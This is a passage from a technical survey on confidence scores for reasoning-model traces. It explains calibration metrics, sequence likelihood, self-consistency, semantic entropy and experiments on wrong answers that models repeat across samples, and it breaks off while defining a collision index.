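# Confidence Estimation for the Reasoning Traces of Large Reasoning Models, Compared with Likelihood and Self-Consistency Baselines

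## What a confidence score for a reasoning trace measures

Confidence estimation assigns a language model's output a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the output is to be right. A clinic or a bank that runs thousands of documents through a model cannot check every result by hand, but it could check the ones with low scores. A program could also hold an answer back, or pass it to a person, when the score falls below a set level. Much recent research concerns models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning gives a method far more text to score, but it is less obvious what "right" should mean for reasoning than for an answer.

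A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. To produce text, a program samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Every token in the output therefore has a probability, and a second run on the same question can give different text and a different answer. Most confidence scores use either the token probabilities or the differences between runs.

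A large reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Many papers call the trace a chain of thought. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) describes training such models by reinforcement learning on large collections of mathematical and scientific problems, or by fine-tuning on text that other reasoning models have produced. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. The model generates both the trace and the answer token by token, in the same process. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, an open-weight model, puts the trace in a channel named "analysis" and the answer in one named "final".

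### Four meanings of "confidence"

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in the company's Claude models, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21), and the answer is 21. Researchers use the word "confidence" for four different things they might want to know about a case like this.

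One thing a confidence score can measure is whether the model can answer the question at all. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, write this as an uncertainty U(x), which depends on the question x and not on any particular trace. Researchers often estimate it by sampling several answers, but they can also estimate it before the model writes anything. For example, a classifier can use the network's internal state for the prompt to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, include P(IK) among the methods they compare. Every trace for the divisor problem gets the same P(IK) score, including the traces with mistakes.

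A score can instead indicate whether a particular answer is correct given its trace. Li and colleagues write this score as U(x, r), where r is the trace, and convert it into a confidence that should equal the probability that the final answer is correct (z = 1) rather than incorrect (z = 0). Two traces for the same question can therefore get different scores. Averaging the probability of a correct answer over all the traces the model might write gives the model's ability on the question, meaning the probability that it answers correctly. No similar formula gives the quality of the reasoning from either probability.

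A confidence score can also apply to a single step, whose correctness can be judged in two ways. Suppose a trace miscopies 1071 as 1017, then divides correctly to reach 3. A grader who checks whether each step follows from the one before will mark one error, while a grader who checks whether each intermediate result is right for the original problem will also reject everything after the slip. Process reward models, which score individual steps, can learn either convention from their training labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split each trace into chunks at wording that signals a change of direction, such as a self-correction, and had a language model, GPT-5-nano, grade every chunk by the process they used for whole responses. That process compares a response with a reference answer, so a chunk label probably records whether the model has reached the right answer yet rather than whether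 the chunk's inference holds.

Finally, someone may want to know whether the whole trace is valid, meaning that every step follows from the question and the steps before it. For example, a trace might find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by multiplying the primes they share, 3 and 7, on the principle that the greatest common divisor is always the product of the shared primes. The answer, 21, is correct, but the principle is false, because for 12 and 36 it gives 6 instead of 12. An ideal score for this trace would be 1 for answer correctness and 0 for validity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that right answers can follow unreliable steps and that wrong answers can follow logically reliable ones. Measuring how common these mismatches are requires grading the reasoning itself.

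Almost all published work evaluates confidence scores only on whether the final answer is correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues define the task as predicting this correctness, and Devic and colleagues test trace length against the same kind of label. Li and colleagues aim to score the reliability of both the path and its final answer, but the label z they test against contains no information about the path. Much of the reason is probably that answers are easier to check. A program can instantly match a multiple-choice answer against a reference, while checking validity means reading thousands of tokens and judging each step. Unless researchers also grade the steps, a good result for "reasoning confidence" shows only that the score predicts answer correctness.

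### The access each kind of score needs

Some confidence scores need only a model's output text. One is verbalized confidence, which comes from prompting the model to give a number, or a phrase such as "highly likely", along with its answer. Devic and colleagues propose trace length as a signal in its own right, with longer traces meaning lower confidence. A classifier can also score the full text of the trace, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues include this approach in their benchmark.

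A user who has access to token probabilities has more options. The oldest baseline, sequence likelihood, combines the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote. Other methods use the spread of the distribution at particular positions. Devic and colleagues count "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model often spreads its probability over many possible continuations.

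Internal activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output, and normally only someone who runs the model can access them. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations. One such method, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues use as a baseline, applies a probe to each chunk of the trace in turn. It takes the confidence from the first chunk whose score passes a threshold, or from the final chunk if none does.

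Self-consistency samples a model many times and uses the share of samples that reach the same answer as the confidence score. It needs only the final answers, so it works even when everything else about the model is hidden. However, ten samples require generating ten traces, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive when each trace runs to thousands of tokens.

The levels of access overlap somewhat. Li and colleagues score a closed model's trace without its token probabilities by feeding the trace to two other models that they run themselves. They compare the two models' predictions for the next token at each position and lower the confidence as strong disagreements accumulate. This method still requires the exact text of the trace.

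### What commercial models expose

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give customers the raw traces of their hosted reasoning models. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and a request that tries to draw out the reasoning in the visible answer may be refused. According to an OpenAI guide from the GPT-5.5 period, the company withholds raw reasoning tokens and provides summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers a Gemini 4 model, describes an encrypted signature that accompanies every thought step and a summary that developers can turn on.

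Token probabilities have also become harder to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameters that request them whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with reasoning off there is no trace to score.

Google has reduced access to Gemini's token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced their availability on the company's cloud platform and presented them as a view into the model's choices. A year later, a developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing on the newer models. According to the reply in the thread, this is intended, and the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities.

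Outsiders therefore cannot compute the sequence likelihood of a trace from these hosted models or probe their activations. A classifier trained on raw traces would have to score a summary written by another model, and its accuracy may not carry over. Outsiders can still use stated confidence, self-consistency and trace length. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Google reports a count of thought tokens. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output, so a customer can estimate its length by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the total output tokens.

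Self-consistency is also restricted on the GPT-6 models. OpenAI tells developers to omit the temperature parameter, which sets how randomly the model chooses tokens, when reasoning is on. Users therefore cannot raise the temperature to get more varied samples.

For these reasons, research on traces, token probabilities and activations relies heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models tend to be small. The six in the benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues have between about 4 and 33 billion parameters, and the ones Devic and colleagues tested have 7 or 32 billion. Outsiders mostly cannot test whether findings about these models hold for the largest commercial systems.

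### How researchers grade a score

Suppose a method scores each of N traces, and each trace's final answer is marked correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Four measures of the method's quality are in common use.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace in which the correct trace has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

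Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the scores can pass for probabilities. Among traces with a score near 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To compute it, divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, put each trace in the bin for its score, and take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Then average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of traces:

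$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of traces in bin m. Zero is the best value. Li and colleagues use 20 bins, but 10 is also common.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score s and the outcome z:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a method that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, so a single Brier score does not show which of them caused it to be high.

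A risk-coverage curve shows how often a system is wrong when it answers only if it is confident enough. The curve is built by accepting traces in order of score, highest first. Coverage is the share of traces accepted so far, and risk is the share of those accepted that are wrong. With a useful score, risk stays low until coverage is high.

These measures can give very different results. For example, if seven of ten traces are correct, one method might give every trace a score of 0.7, while another gives 0.99 to each correct trace and 0.90 to each incorrect one.

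| Scores | AUROC | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Risk at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all ten | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 on average |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.90 if incorrect | 1 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the traces are correct, but it cannot distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones. The other method separates them perfectly but has a poor ECE of 0.263, because all ten traces land in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.963 and accuracy is 0.7. The ECE also depends on how the bins are defined. It rises to 0.277 if a score of exactly 0.90 falls in the bin below, and with 20 bins it is 0.277 whichever bin that score falls in.

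The Brier score favours the constant method, even though the second method is better for filtering out errors, since any cut-off between 0.90 and 0.99 removes all three. The second method is also easy to recalibrate. Given some labelled examples, a developer can map 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, which reduces both ECE and the Brier score to zero. No such mapping can separate correct from incorrect traces under the constant method, because they all have the same score. Devic and colleagues use the same example of a uniform 70% to argue that AUROC is the most useful measure for scores like stated confidence, where the choice to read "very likely" as 0.90 or 0.95 is arbitrary.

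The case for ECE is that many users will take the score at face value, and a score of 0.90 on answers that are always wrong would mislead them badly. Li and colleagues want a score that people can read directly as confidence, and they use ECE as their main measure. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that estimators tuned for AUROC alone were often badly calibrated, so they tuned for 0.6 times AUROC plus 0.4 times (1 − ECE). On the ten traces, this mixture gives 0.70 to the constant score and 0.89 to the other, the reverse of the Brier ranking. Because the ranking depends on the measure, a claim that one method beats another should name the measure.

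ECE also depends on the set of questions. A constant score of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 on a set where seven traces in ten are correct, but an ECE of 0.4 on a harder set where three in ten are correct.

AUROC can also be high for a method that ignores the content of the traces. Suppose the ten traces answer two questions, five traces each, and the model gets the easy question right every time and the hard one right twice. A method that looks only at the question could give 1.0 to every trace for the easy question and 0.4 to every trace for the hard one. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.12, and its AUROC is 0.86, because 15 of the 21 pairs of correct and incorrect traces are in the right order and the other six are ties. These results are strong by the usual standards, but on the hard question, where a user most needs help, the method cannot tell the two correct traces from the three incorrect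 ones. To show that the trace itself carries information, researchers have to compare traces for the same question or otherwise adjust for difficulty, as Devic and colleagues did for trace length.

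## Theory: what sequence likelihood and self-consistency estimate

Sequence likelihood and self-consistency both depend on the probabilities a language model assigns to each next token. In the formulas below, x is the question, r is the reasoning trace, and a is the final answer. The output y is r followed by a and has L tokens, y_1 to y_L.

### Scores from a single output

The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Products of thousands of numbers below 1 are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

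$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_{<t} means all the tokens before position t. This sum is the oldest form of sequence likelihood. Every term is zero or negative, so the sum falls as the text grows. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5,000-token trace has a total probability of about 10⁻²²⁹ and a 10,000-token trace about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Neither number can be used as a probability of being correct, and they differ only because the traces differ in length.

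Dividing the sum by L gives the mean log-probability, and perplexity is a rescaled version of the mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log p(y \mid x)\right)$$

A model that assigned equal probability to k tokens at every position would have a perplexity of k, and the minimum is 1. Both traces above have a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes a software library of uncertainty methods that includes both the summed and the averaged score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, and that it has little theoretical justification despite some practical success. Experiments on trace length are needed to determine whether the assumption holds for reasoning traces.

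A narrower score uses only the tokens of the final answer:

$$p(a \mid x, r) = \prod_{t \in a} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model assigns probabilities to these tokens given the trace, which limits what the score can detect. Once a trace ends with "so the greatest common divisor is 3", the token "3" will probably get a probability near 1, whether or not 3 is right. The score then mostly measures how strongly the trace favors one answer.

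Token entropy measures the spread of the distribution at one position, over every token v in the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy H_t of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it does not depend on which token is then sampled. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is low, at 0.056 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). But if the unlikely token is sampled, its log-probability of −4.6 greatly reduces the log-likelihood of the sequence. A method can average H_t over the whole output or, as some newer methods do, over a short window of tokens.

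### Scores from repeated samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to get better answers from models that predate today's large reasoning models. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, sampled 40 new solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% when the model always chose the most likely next token. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate.

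With K samples and answers a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᴷ⁾, there are two versions of the agreement share:

$$q_K(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = a], \qquad q_K = \max_b q_K(b)$$

*TrAC* (2026) reports both q_K(a), the share of samples that support a given answer, and q_K, the share that support the winner. The two differ when a user sees the answer from one trace and most of the other samples disagree with it. The winner's share also tends to be too high in small samples, because taking the maximum favors answers that happened to be drawn more often than their probability would predict. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the winner's share averages 0.62 instead of 0.50 with ten samples, and it is always 1 with one sample.

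Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and hard for sentences. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for the harder case. Their method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller language model trained to detect implication. It then adds up the probabilities within each cluster c and takes the entropy over clusters:

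$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Their example is a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy, calculated over three separate outputs, is 0.94. Semantic entropy, calculated with the first two combined, is 0.33, which better describes a model that names the same city 90% of the time.

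The sum over a cluster includes outputs that the program never sampled, so in practice the entropy has to be estimated. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) rescaled the cluster probabilities of the sampled answers so that they add up to 1. They also proposed a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the samples. For a maths problem with a short numerical answer, each cluster is one answer, so discrete semantic entropy is the entropy of the vote shares.

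Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, and its discrete version did about as well. Entropy without clustering, computed from the length-normalised probability of each sampled output, reached 0.691. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) lists a version without length normalisation, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the negative summed log-probabilities of the samples. The outputs in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues were single sentences. On a trace of thousands of tokens, either version of unclustered entropy would include every choice of wording.

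### One trace and the sum over all traces

A model can reach the same answer in many ways. The probability that it gives answer a is therefore a sum over every trace it could write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Summing over the traces r is called marginalising, and Wang and colleagues described their procedure as "sample-and-marginalize". There are too many traces to list, but sampling estimates the sum. Each sampled output gives answer a with probability p(a | x), so the expected value of q_K(a) is p(a | x). Its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/K, where p = p(a | x). The likelihood of one output, p(r | x) p(a | x, r), is a single term of the same sum.

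This holds for the distribution the program samples from. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and only among the 40 most likely tokens at each position. These settings change the token probabilities, so the agreement share estimates the answer probabilities of the altered distribution. A likelihood computed from the unaltered probabilities describes a slightly different distribution.

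For example, suppose a model can write only four traces when asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In one trace it miscopies a number and gets 3 (answer A), and in the other three it gets 21 (answer B). Each trace always leads to the same answer.

| Trace | Answer | Probability | Tokens | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 10 | −0.120 | 1.128 |
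| 2 | B | 0.25 | 10 | −0.139 | 1.149 |
| 3 | B | 0.25 | 20 | −0.069 | 1.072 |
| 4 | B | 0.20 | 40 | −0.040 | 1.041 |

The most likely single trace has probability 0.30 and gives A. The other three traces give B, with a total probability of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.70, so B is the more likely answer. Self-consistency estimates each answer's total probability. With ten samples, B gets a majority about 85% of the time and ties with A about 10% of the time. The entropy is 1.38 nats over the four traces but 0.61 nats over the two answers.

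Mean log-probability favours B only because of the trace lengths in the table. It ranks trace 4 highest, although that is the trace the model is least likely to write. If trace 1 had 40 tokens and trace 4 had 10, the mean would favour A. Answer-token probability is 1 for all four traces, so it cannot separate them.

Now suppose traces 2, 3 and 4, which reach B, all contain the false principle from earlier, that the greatest common divisor is always the product of the shared primes. In a second model, the corresponding traces have the same probabilities and lengths but divide correctly at every step. Reasoning validity is 0 for each of these traces in the first model and 1 in the second. Each trace's likelihood is the same in both models, and so is the total probability of B, 0.70. Agreement cannot distinguish the models when their answer probabilities are the same, because it uses only the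 answer from each trace.

Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them also shows how the two baselines diverge. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applies the power to the distribution over answers. In the example, a power of 2 raises B's share from 0.70 to 0.84, and as the power grows the share approaches 1, so the limit is the answer that self-consistency would choose with unlimited samples. Applying the power to whole traces eventually favors A instead. B still has 0.65 at a power of 2, but A has 0.75 at a power of 10 because trace 1 is beginning to dominate.

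This helps explain the results of an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who weighted each of PaLM's sampled solutions by its probability before adding up the votes. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% with plain voting to 59.9%. Sampling already draws likely solutions more often, so the extra weight in effect squares their probability. Weights based on the length-averaged probability gave 74.1%. Wang and colleagues found that these averages were nearly equal for all the solutions, and concluded that the model could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones well by this measure. Accuracy dropped to 22.1% when they divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, leaving only the average likelihood, which shows that almost all of the useful information in this experiment was in the vote count.

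More samples reduce the noise in a vote, but they do not make the most probable answer correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to show that each answer's share of the vote converges to its probability as the number of samples grows, so a correct answer that is less probable than some wrong answer eventually loses every time. If A were the correct answer in the example, a single sample would be right 30% of the time, a vote among ten samples only about 10% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a vote among thousands almost never. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer. It found that on 6.6% of problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but a more common wrong answer won the vote.

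### Sampling error and model error

How much of the error in a confidence score would disappear with more samples? Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, answer this by splitting the error in two. They start from the expected squared distance between an answer's confidence score and its correctness z, which is 1 or 0. This is the Brier score for a single answer. For the agreement share from n samples, it equals

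$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p - z)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

where p is again the model's probability of giving that answer. The estimation error is pure sampling variance and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The model error is the distance between the model's own answer probability and the truth, and no amount of sampling changes it.

For answer B in the example, p is 0.70. Ten samples give an estimation error of 0.021, and forty give about 0.005. The model error is 0.09 if B is correct and 0.49 if B is wrong, so sampling noise is a small part of the total error even with ten samples. Model error in this sense does not measure the quality of the reasoning, because it would be 0.09 for a correct B however many false steps the traces contained.

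The likelihood of a trace, by contrast, has no sampling noise, because a program can read off the exact probability once it has sampled the trace. Zhou and colleagues give unsampled traces a score of zero. The chance of missing a trace of probability p in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. For trace 1 it is 0.70 after one draw and 0.03 after ten. The estimation term they derive for likelihood is proportional to this chance. The term can be negative for a wrong trace, because zero is an accurate score for a wrong trace that was not sampled.

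Likelihood usually has a larger model error, however, because a correct answer's probability is spread over many traces. Zhou and colleagues prove that agreement's model error is no larger than likelihood's if sampling is unlimited and every wrong trace leads to a different wrong answer. Their proof sums squared errors over answers for agreement and over traces for likelihood. In the example, if B is correct, the totals are 0.18 for agreement and about 1.86 for likelihood. If A is correct, three wrong traces share an answer, which breaks the second condition, and agreement has the larger total, 0.98 compared with about 0.66 for likelihood. The theoretical advantage of agreement therefore depends on wrong traces reaching different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers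 coincide more often.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two baselines by adding up the probabilities of the distinct sampled traces that reach each answer. In the example, once traces 2, 3 and 4 have each been sampled at least once, the sum gives B's exact probability, 0.70, however often each trace came up. Their full method, RPC, first discards traces that seem to belong to a low-probability group. It finds this group by fitting a mixture of two distributions to the trace probabilities, but it keeps any trace with an above-average probability.

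They tested RPC on four sets of competition maths problems with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Accuracy and calibration improved modestly, with average accuracy rising from 24.82% with self-consistency to 26.11% and average ECE falling from 0.134 to 0.124. RPC also matched self-consistency's best accuracy with at most half as many samples, for example 32 instead of 112 on MathOdyssey, which is a useful saving in computation. Most of this saving depended on the discarding step, since summing probabilities alone saved no samples on two of the four sets.

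The theory fits long traces less well. If k traces reach an answer and share its probability p equally, then in Zhou and colleagues' analysis the error in estimating p from summed trace probabilities shrinks roughly like (1 − p/k)ⁿ, where n is the number of samples. With p = 0.70, k = 3 and n = 10, this factor is 0.07. If a million traces share the same 0.70, it is 0.99999, and the exponential advantage is gone. A real model can phrase a solution of several thousand tokens in far more than a million ways, so a few dozen samples cover almost none of the answer's total probability.

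The experiments also seem to use a different quantity from the proofs. The likelihood baseline averaged 21.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.731, which implies an average confidence of about 0.95. The raw probability of a solution hundreds of tokens long would be close to zero, so the tests almost certainly used some normalised form. In a further test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which does write long traces, Zhou and colleagues computed the probability from only part of the output, apparently the response after the trace. With 16 samples, RPC raised accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 70.4% to 76.5%. This gain is larger, but it supports using the likelihood of the written-up solution rather than that of the trace.

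### Low perplexity on wrong outputs

Averaging over a long text can hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose 9,999 tokens have a probability of 0.999 each and one has a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.0024, compared with 1.0010 if that token had been like the others. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem about Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

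Their setting is a copying task. The model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and it must reproduce the string. At each step it writes the likeliest token, so there is no randomness. Suppose there is an infinite string α such that the model copies every initial part of it correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − γ for each correct bit. Then for any margin ε > 0, however small, and for every sufficiently large length N, there is another string β of length N that the model copies incorrectly even though

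$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is 0 and the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings tends to zero, the best possible value.

The proof depends on a continuity result from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For a large class of Transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the input tokens, other than the last one, changes the next-token probabilities only slightly. The permitted fraction depends on the model but not on the input's length. To construct β, Veličković and colleagues flip one bit of α. In a long enough string, one bit is a tiny fraction, so the model's predictions barely change and it writes α again, which is the wrong output for β. The one wrong bit adds a large but bounded penalty to the log-perplexity, and dividing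 by a large enough N makes it as small as desired.

The theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct string, β, whereas a confidence score would use the string the model actually wrote. The problem is at least as bad for that string. By the same continuity result, every bit of the model's wrong output has a probability close to 1 − γ or higher. No token is improbable, so using the single least likely token instead of averaging would also miss the error.

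Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string with a final 1. As the strings got longer, the model's predictions for the two became more alike, their perplexities converged, and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early stop.

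Several of the assumptions hold only partly for real traces. The requirement on the network is mild. The vectors that encode token positions must stay within a fixed range, and Pasten and colleagues note that this covers the common rotary and sinusoidal schemes but not some others, such as attention that scales with the logarithm of the input length. Choosing the most likely token at every step is a stronger assumption, since programs usually sample. Veličković and colleagues extend the argument to sampling when N × γ is far below 1. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, γ would have to be far below 0.0001. Real traces contain many points where several continuations are reasonable, so they will rarely meet this condition throughout, though a long stretch of copying or routine arithmetic might.

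Copying also differs from answering a question, which can have many good traces, because it has exactly one right output. The continuity result may not apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because Pasten and colleagues' proof covers a fixed number of reasoning steps but not a number that grows with the input. A trace could, for instance, restate the changed bit many times, until it was no longer a tiny fraction of the text. They leave open what Transformers can do when the number of steps grows with the input.

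The theorem also establishes only that miscopied strings exist, not how common such errors are. Another test by Pasten and colleagues provides some evidence that models miss small changes in practice. They wrote 100 short Python functions in two versions, one correct and one with a single token changed to cause a syntax error, and asked models whether the code would compile. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the difference in 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 in none. Both are small, older models answering without a long trace, so the rates should not be applied to current reasoning models. The test does show the mechanism on an ordinary task, where one token determines whether the code is correct.

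Veličković and colleagues also consider choosing between models by their perplexity on correct answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.47. A model that is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.85 has a log-perplexity of 0.42, so perplexity favours the less accurate model. This result concerns penalties for overconfidence across a set of questions with known answers, and does not directly show whether perplexity can rank traces from one model.

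### Truth and validity

All of these scores are functions of the model's output distribution or of samples from it. If that distribution stayed fixed while the correct answer or the set of valid inferences changed, every score would stay the same. So no theorem about likelihood or agreement alone can guarantee that a high score means a correct answer or sound reasoning. Linking the scores to either one also requires facts about how models make mistakes.

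There are reasons to expect likelihood and self-consistency to be linked to answer correctness. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to make them more probable, at least on problems like those in training. Wang and colleagues also hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while mistakes lead to different ones. This hypothesis can fail. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training produced systematic reasoning errors.

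The case for a link to validity is weaker. A reward that depends only on the final answer raises the probability of any trace that reaches the correct answer, including one that uses a false principle. The same principle can produce agreement on a wrong answer to a different question. If the model in the example multiplied the shared primes with the same probability of 0.70 when asked about 12 and 36, those traces would all give 6 instead of 12, and the agreement share would still be about 0.70.

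## Controlled experiments on self-consistency

Using agreement as a measure of confidence depends on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's mistakes scatter over different answers. If its wrong answers match each other as often as its correct ones do, eight matching samples are little better evidence of correctness than one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often wrong answers match, and how this changes with a model's size, its use of reasoning and the kind of question.

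### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case in which a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, which they call a self-consistent error. They first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The short factual questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia).

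Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. As these models improve, self-consistent errors, which more sampling cannot expose, make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Tan and colleagues also built test sets that mixed correct answers with only one kind of error. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Much of that drop follows from the definition, because an error that all samples repeat has an entropy near zero, the most confident value possible, and hardly any correct answer can score better.

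Methods that do not compare samples also did worse, which is more informative. AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63 for token probabilities, and from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86 for probes trained and tested on the same collection. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble correct answers in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser degree, in its activations. None of these models had reasoning training, and Tan and colleagues left identifying the cause of the errors to future controlled experiments.

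### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data and size, among other things, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The experiment ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, with the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and grader. With reasoning off, the models still wrote out some working, using about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with 6,300 with reasoning on. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with a much shorter solution.

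To check whether the results were specific to Qwen3, the experiments also included two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. This made eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 32,768 tokens, for a total of 74,944 samples. Three of the five benchmarks have mathematics problems with open-ended answers. These are MATH-500 and two American competitions, AIME and AMC. The other two are multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects with ten options each. The grader accepted only exact matches.

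To measure how much errors coincide, Althoubi used a collision index. For one problem, let n be the number of wrong samples and n_a the number that give a particular wrong answer a. The index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

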